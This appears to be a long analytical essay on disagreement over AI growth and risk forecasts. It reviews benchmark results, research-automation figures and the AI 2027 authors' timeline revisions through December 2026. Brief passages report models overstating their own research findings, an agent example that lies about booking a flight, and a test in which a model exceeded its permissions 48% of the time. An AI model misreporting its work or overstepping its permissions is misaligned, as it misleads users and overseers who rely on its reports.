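An August 2026 article in Asterisk Magazine describes a split between economists, who almost all expect AI to produce growth below 3% a year, and people close to the AI industry, who expect much more, possibly 30%. Both sides have argued their case at length for years, with little effect on each other. The article is credited only to the magazine, but its writer is a sceptic who took part in Asterisk's 2023 debate on explosive growth, and is probably the economist Matt Clancy.

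The explanation is that the arguments are weak. People adjust their beliefs in proportion to the strength of new evidence, so weak evidence should hardly change them. Their starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. The writer's example is a 2026 model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which AI does a growing share of the economy's tasks, including inventing new ideas. Under some assumptions growth passes 20% and heads towards infinity, and under others it continues as usual. A reader who already expects one of these outcomes can find assumptions that produce it.

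The median superforecaster's final forecast of a 2.5% chance of explosive growth corresponds to odds of 1 to 39, and the AI experts' 25% to odds of 1 to 3. To move the superforecaster to the experts' view, an argument would need to be 13 times as likely to turn up in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. But intelligent people can write a persuasive case for explosive growth in either world, so hearing one should count for much less. The gap over catastrophe in the second study is far larger, since going from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200.

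The writer admits that the explanation is nearly circular, since an argument that persuades no one is weak by definition. The explanation is more than a new label only if it fits the results better than other explanations do.

It fits the reasons concerned participants gave for changing their forecasts. Three cited events in the news, and at most two or three cited something they might have learned in the study. One would expect this if events are stronger evidence than arguments, though the numbers are tiny.

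The explanation that the arguments were weak fits the tournament less well. The superforecasters' odds on explosive growth roughly halved, from 1 in 19 to 1 in 39, which took them further from the experts. If every argument in the tournament was weak, something else must have moved them. Possibly the superforecasters found some arguments strong, such as the point that the modern world economy has never grown that fast, and the experts had already taken those into account. If so, arguments might persuade people who reason alike and fail only between camps.

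Alexander's explanation, that participants had engaged too little, is now much less convincing. The sceptics in the second study spent a median of 80 hours on it and questioned specialists directly. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side would have listed them. Some doubt remains, because the concerned group spent less than half as much time, and the institute did not ask participants directly whether their opponents understood them. Summarising a view is also easier than feeling persuaded by it. But if too little engagement were the only problem, 80 hours should have moved the median sceptic by more than 0.02 points.

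A better objection is to how the institute selected participants for the second study. It recruited sceptics who still put extinction below 1% after months in the tournament, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. It chose concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side clearly, which favours people with settled opinions. The second study is therefore poor evidence of how undecided people would respond. Selection can't explain the tournament's result, however, because the institute did not pick those 169 people for holding extreme views. The tournament's participants engaged less but were less selected than the second study's, and neither group converged.

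Another possibility is that the institute asked about events too far away. What happens by 2030 may reveal little about 2100, so even perfect near-term cruxes could leave most of the gap open. This is compatible with the weak-arguments explanation, since distance is one reason the available evidence is weak. This possibility also suggests scoring people on nearer questions and trusting those who do well.

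The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

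These errors should move superforecasters towards the experts' view of how fast AI improves. They are much weaker evidence about explosive growth or catastrophe, because the sceptics' case never depended heavily on slow progress in mathematics. The two groups were also equally accurate overall, which gives neither a reason to defer to the other in general.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement is not about AI. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

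Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the arithmetic depends on which outcome people think needs explaining. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their chances, which gives a small chance of extinction. The concerned group lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those chances, which gives a small chance of survival. In an invented example with five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%, though no fact about AI differs between the two calculations.

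Trust in the source of an argument may matter as much as starting beliefs. Sceptics would learn almost nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, but a good deal if superforecasters did. If people discount an argument because of its source, it may be stronger than it appears in these studies. An experiment could separate the effect of trust from that of starting beliefs by giving similar forecasters the same argument, attributed to a trusted source for some and a distrusted one for others.

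## How the shared predictions had fared by December 2026

One of the joint statement's forecasts was out of date within six months. The five authors had written in Asterisk that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science." In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and by December AI had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Most of the other forecasts are for 2027 or later, so for now one can only say whether they seem on track.

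| Shared forecast | Falls due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Overtaken in May 2026 |
| Most existing benchmarks saturate | "The next few years" | Well on the way |
| One AI system saturates every benchmark on the 2025 list | 2027 or 2028 | Open, and fairly close |
| AI cannot work alone for long | Until strong AGI | Overtaken where a computer can check the work |
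| AI research speeds up, "but not dramatically so" | Until strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI still regularly fails at simple tasks | 2029 | Holding |
| AI remains unfit for high-assurance settings | 2029 | Open, but too weakly worded to fail |
| AI spreads through the economy fairly gradually | Until strong AGI | Holding |
| No strong AGI, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Open |
| AI is at least as big a deal as the internet | No date | Too vague to judge |

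### New science

The geometry conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder, a news site, reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

By late July another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. According to the conjecture, closed loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice if cutting a single link never splits the network. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million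 dollars for each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the Riemann proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The forecast made no exception for mathematics, though a defender could argue that mathematics isn't really science. The results also now extend to physics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release in November.

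A better defence is that the AI did not act "independently", since people still chose many of the problems and set the models to work. But most junior scientists also work on problems that someone else picked, and they still make discoveries. Anthropic also reported that on 16 October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. AI might still be unable to run a laboratory by itself in 2029, but that is a much narrower claim than the one the five authors signed.

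Many others were wrong too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

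Mathematics is also the field where the speed limit should matter least. A model can try a proof, check it and try again without waiting for patients, customers or traffic, much as AlphaZero could play chess against itself. So these results refute the shared forecast but do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning from the real world is slow.

### Scores on the 2025 benchmarks

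On most of the benchmarks that the joint statement lists, AI had come a long way towards saturation by December 2026.

| Benchmark | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% without tools (Mythos 5), 64.7% with them (Mythos Preview) | By June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 95.5% (Mythos 5) | June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% (Mythos 5) | June 2026 |
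| ARC-AGI-2, private test | 91.25% (Fields Model) | December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, with a setup that preserves the model's reasoning (GPT-6.2 Astra) | December 2026 |

The June figures come from R&D World (2026), which compared five models. Mythos 5 is the version of Anthropic's model that only approved organisations can use, while the public gets it as Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest obstacle to saturating every benchmark on the list. With tools, Mythos 5 scored 64.5% on it, slightly less than the earlier Mythos Preview's 64.7%. The joint statement compares AI on each question with an expert in that question's subject, and even the higher score is probably still below that standard. Because the forecast covers the whole list, one unsaturated benchmark leaves it open, whatever models score on RE-Bench and MLE-Bench.

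Fields Model also doesn't count towards the forecast of a single system. Yi-Chia Chen built it for the ARC Prize, a competition in which entries run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was one of four to pass 85%, while the 2025 winner scored 24.03%. That is fast progress on ARC-AGI-2, but the five authors meant one general system that nobody tunes for each test.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, is much closer to what they meant, but it also shows how hard it can be to decide when a benchmark has saturated. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score depended on the *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard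 harness, which lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. At the same "high" setting, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, so memory accounted for about 45 points. The run with memory also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $41,000. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. On one of the games, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

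Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher score because of the gap and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Her headline goes too far, because the harness contains no knowledge of the games and human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower score is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the higher one is a better guide to what the system can do. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, though the median tester is not the "expert human" of the joint statement. Since people can solve all the games, 99.9% is effectively saturation. Faisal reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

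Benchmark makers meanwhile keep releasing harder versions. R&D World's June table covers Terminal-Bench 2.1, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting results on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The five authors included "standard extensions" of existing benchmarks in their forecast, so each harder version makes the forecast harder to satisfy.

### High scores and useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor signed the benchmark forecast because they thought saturated benchmarks would prove little about jobs. The best evidence for this view comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

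Models also have much room to improve on newer benchmarks built from valuable work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on chip design, law, finance, biology and several other fields, and the best scored 12%. That score is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems, because people who build a benchmark to track the best models have good reason to pick tasks those models fail. Hong's finding is harder to dismiss because the tasks came from an ordinary workplace, though one small research group is hardly typical of the economy.

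Results in mathematics support the other camp. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, the best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, according to Todd. Over the same months AI began to solve previously unsolved problems, so in this field the benchmark did signal useful ability, and fairly quickly.

The difference may be how easily someone can check the result. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, but a report for a colleague can be wrong in many ways that only an experienced reader notices, and it has to fit a purpose that nobody wrote down in full. If this explains the difference, benchmark saturation should be good evidence of AI's ability in coding and formal reasoning and much weaker evidence of its ability in management or legal advice. Neither camp's general statement about benchmarks would then hold for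 every kind of work.

### AI systems doing AI research

METR's *time horizon*, which bears on the forecast that AI would be unable to work alone for long, is the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April, and Todd thinks it is on track to reach six by the end of the year.

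AI has completed some projects far bigger than three to six hours of human work. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's supervision. In tests before its November release, Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours, though the earlier proof, which was public by November, may have helped. People still set up such projects and step in when they go wrong, but the forecast no longer fits AI's performance on work where a computer can check each step.

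This matters most to the dispute in research on AI itself, where the companies' own figures show rapid change. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

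Both figures are imperfect measures of AI progress. Anthropic's 26% relies on ratings from its own models. OpenAI's 46% covers tasks that staff chose to give to agents, and people tend to hand over what they think an agent can do. That figure understates progress since March if staff delegate more ambitious tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks agents fail at. The results also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

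AI models did much worse on tests of original research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models spend thousands of dollars on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human authors had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the human authors rejected both results.

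This is what one would expect from the CSET workshop's ladder of AI research. AI had climbed the engineering rungs and was doing part of the work of running experiments, while people still supplied most of the judgement about what to try. It also supports the shared forecast that once AI speeds up part of the work, something else becomes the bottleneck. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have gone 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, which is not a dramatic speedup.

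But one measurement suggests a far larger speed-up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data cover only one company's models predicting that company's own code, and they don't show how much of the gain came from AI doing research rather than from people having better ideas or more computing power. But if other companies' records look similar, the shared forecast of a modest speed-up will be very hard to defend.

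### Errands and high-assurance work

AI companies now advertise their models doing nearly all of the errands that the five authors thought AI might still get wrong in 2029. OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra shows the model finding a paediatrician, hunting for an apartment, making an appointment at a motor vehicle office, choosing low-carb snacks and filling in a US income tax form.

This is recognisably the assistant that Narayanan had told Cotra would shift his views if it worked out of the box by the end of 2026. But a company can choose demonstrations that went well, and his test was whether the assistant works well enough that he would want to use it. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of knowledge-work tasks on a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Booking a flight is presumably easier than many of those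 tasks, so the failure rate on errands should be lower than one in four. The assistant exists as a product, but the evidence that it passes Narayanan's test is still weak, and 2026 is almost over.

The strongest evidence for the forecast that AI would keep failing at simple tasks comes from Google DeepMind, where Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four closely related ones. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Given four tries, those five solved at least part of every family. But when they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%.

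Kelly and colleagues call the difference between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time the "family reliability gap." It ran from 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst. The models had the ability but didn't use it consistently, which is the long tail of errors that the joint statement describes. Reasoning only partly fixed the problem, as the five authors had expected. In DeepMind's results, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text and symbols. An agent that navigates a website by looking at the screen depends on visual perception, the weaker skill.

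The test makes AI look less reliable than it is on everyday questions as a whole, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. They also tested only single questions and answers, not agents doing long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

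Small error rates add up quickly for an assistant. If it gets each errand right 97% of the time, does 30 errands a month, and makes mistakes independently, its chance of a month without any is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. At 99.9% the chance is 97%. Many people would put up with the less reliable assistant if it told them when something had gone wrong. In the joint statement's travel example, the agent lies that it has booked the flight. Epoch AI's finding that models overstated their own research results suggests that this fault had not gone away by October.

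High-assurance settings need much more than good average performance. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model with no observed failures may still fail sometimes. By a standard rule of thumb, a system with no failures in *n* independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). To show that an agent misbehaves less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs under realistic conditions. AI may therefore still be unfit for such settings in 2029, which is all that the five authors claimed.

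### Diffusion and jobs

So far, AI has spread through the economy fairly gradually, as forecast. Software is the best test of the forecast because programmers adopted AI early and used it heavily.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so most of the extra code had not yet become extra products that people used.

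A rough calculation shows how ordinary bottlenecks could produce this. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest of the work of releasing software unchanged. If coding takes a share *f* of the work, a release takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/2.8 of its old time. For releases to rise by 30%, that must equal 1/1.3, which gives *f* ≈ 0.36. On these assumptions, coding is a little over a third of the work, and even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The study doesn't establish these figures, partly because the 180% increase assumed here is the top of its range. But the example fits the objection about bottlenecks that Narayanan made to Kokotajlo in June 2025.

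Kokotajlo's side could answer that AI will soon do the testing, design and marketing too. Demirer and colleagues' results are compatible with that forecast, which is about later years.

Employment had changed little overall. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has had no large effects on output or jobs so far. Call centres are among the first places to look for job losses, because chatbots can do some of the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended more than a decade of growth but averaged less than 2% a year. In the Philippines, where the industry is a major employer, its trade association counted about 60,000 more contact centre and business process workers in 2025.

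Use and spending grew faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters on Todd's panel thought AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. That is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. A technology can grow very quickly from a small base and still leave most of the economy unchanged for years, so both camps can find the trend they expect in the same numbers.

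Kan and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors that can use the best models most profitably, rather than from the whole economy, which the two camps debate. If they are right, diffusion could remain gradual by most measures while a few industries changed very fast. "Fairly gradual" doesn't distinguish that outcome from slow change in every industry, and the joint statement gave no rate of adoption that would count as too fast.

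### Strong AGI by 2029

Strong AGI, in the joint statement's sense, had not arrived by December 2026, though some observers thought it was near. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's November model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI." The model did original academic research for Mollick that Mowshowitz considers interesting and useful. Mowshowitz recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper model for most everyday purposes.

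"Jagged" is the most important word in that phrase, because a model that has solved open problems in physics but falls short of the standard for staff at a research group doesn't meet the joint statement's definition.

Whether strong AGI will arrive before 2029 is a much closer question than it was when the five authors signed. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving 32 months later. At 90% of that speed, it would arrive after about 36 months, in the spring of 2028, and at 70%, after about 46 months, in early 2029.

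This arithmetic has little predictive value. It assumes that one ratio applies throughout, and the two camps disagree least about the scenario's events for 2025 and 2026. Nothing so far has tested the sudden acceleration that the scenario describes for 2027. But if this pace continued, superintelligence would arrive by early 2029, which would mean strong AGI by then too and put the forecast at serious risk.

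### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

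He included his own forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He had predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most. AI passed his 2026 figure within a few months and came close to his 2030 figure more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His other three forecasts, on time horizons, AI-assisted work and revenue, were within the ranges he had given, though his revenue forecast may prove too optimistic.

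Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often made predictions halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Early on, progress tends to multiply a score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a benchmark go from 2% to 4% and expects 6% next is likely to guess far too low.

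Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is less harsh. Its survey asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly good. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. For OSWorld, the median was 60%, which Epoch AI called fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%, but that result later rose to 72.6%.

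These findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's forecasters predicted only one year ahead, and errors about the rate of growth compound over longer periods. Both groups also mostly guessed too low, with the result above the median in each of these three cases. Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's survey was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, although he was among the more bullish members of his panel.

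Todd's scoring is an imperfect test of worldviews. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so faster progress suits his case. More importantly, most of the questions he scored were about benchmarks and revenue, where fast progress troubled Narayanan and Kapoor least. On the question closest to their thesis, the effect on output and jobs, the forecasters who expected little change were right.

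The *AI 2027* scenario did very well in Todd's exercise, and on one point it was too cautious. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This doesn't make the scenario's later chapters proportionally more likely, because a company can sell a lot of AI without automating research.

### Agreement between opponents and accuracy

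The forecast about new science was the first to fail, even though both camps had accepted it. Readers of the joint statement could easily have assumed that its shared forecasts were especially safe, because the camps disagree about nearly everything else but agreed about early 2029.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the people who agree make their mistakes independently. If each camp is wrong about one forecast in five and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4% of forecasts. If the errors have a common cause, the figure can be as high as 20%, at which point the second camp's agreement adds no evidence.

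The two camps probably got the forecast about science wrong for the same reason. They put it in the same sentence as the forecast that people would still do most jobs, in a passage about a world without strong AGI. Both seem to have expected scientific discovery by AI to come with strong AGI or shortly before it, along with reliability and the ability to replace workers. In 2026 discovery came without the others. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could still miscount coffee mugs, and most people went to work as usual.

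How the forecasts fared also depended on how the five authors chose them. They looked for statements everyone could sign, rather than those most likely to be true. When the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, they were treating that forecast as only slightly more likely than not.

The *Brier score* shows how much the missing probabilities matter. It squares the difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. To take invented numbers, suppose *AI 2027* had given the forecast about science a 55% chance of coming true and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 95%. After the forecast failed, *AI 2027* would have scored 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and Narayanan and Kapoor 0.95² ≈ 0.90. One camp's score would have been three times as bad as the other's on a forecast both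 had signed, but with no probabilities on record, nobody can say which camp did worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. In the first 13 months after the joint statement, the reverse was true. The forecasts about what AI could do were too cautious, or are close to proving so, while the forecasts that jobs and daily life would change slowly have held. However, predicting little change over a single year is usually right, and about two thirds of the period from the statement to early 2029 remains.

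## How far apart the camps stand at the end of 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025 and then to much earlier ones during 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor now say they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but neither appears to have published a new probability, so only the *AI 2027* camp's change can be measured.

### The AI 2027 authors' medians

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
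|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Superintelligence | Before 2030 | – | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | – |
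| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | – |

The rows do not form a single series because the AI Futures Project kept changing the milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is slightly less demanding than the coder in *AI 2027*. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's nearest equivalent to strong AGI is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

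Forecasts moved later in 2025 partly because modelling improved. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected less of a speedup in research from AI that could not yet do all the coding. Events in 2026 went against that judgement.

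By April 2026 the predicted dates were getting earlier again. METR's time horizon had grown faster than the group expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

A rough calculation shows how much those two changes matter. The horizon at 80% success was about three hours that month. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon was 11 doublings away, or 60 months at the old rate. A one-year horizon was 9.4 doublings away, or 38 months at the new one. Changing two estimates brings the date forward by nearly two years. (The group's own model assumes that growth speeds up, so its dates are earlier than these.)

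In August the group added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no speedup. Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was then 2, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

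The answer depends heavily on the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. The answer is 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him basically the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be. The group also admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

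In the August update, the group also specified that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. Until then the authors had not thought much about this, and some had assumed it while others had not. This may account for part of any difference between the older and newer dates.

In a Lawfare podcast episode recorded on 3 August 2026, Kokotajlo said that Larsen's median date for superintelligence was 2030 and that he himself expected it sooner. He defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper, which is close to the joint statement's strong AGI. If the two terms are treated as equivalent, Larsen's median had moved three years earlier since November 2025. He and Kokotajlo were then promoting *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario, in which the United States and China agree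 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that all six authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2028.

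The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculate from this that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4.

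The group's model had made this look unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. In August, Lifland had set his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but the mistake that turned up had made the model's forecast too slow.

The authors then tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

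| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in surveys | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

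Most of these dates fall in 2027. Most of the simple estimates leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which would make the dates earlier. But nearly all the estimates extend the recent past, much of it at Anthropic, so they will all be wrong together if Anthropic's year was unusual. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the few runs that matched the present situation, in a model that had given that situation a very low probability. The analysis reached no strong conclusion about what was wrong with the model. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later.

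They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that there might be errors. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

Some sympathetic readers thought they had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%." He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. The question is fair, but an outside estimate deserves more trust than a company's own, particularly when the company is about to sell shares.

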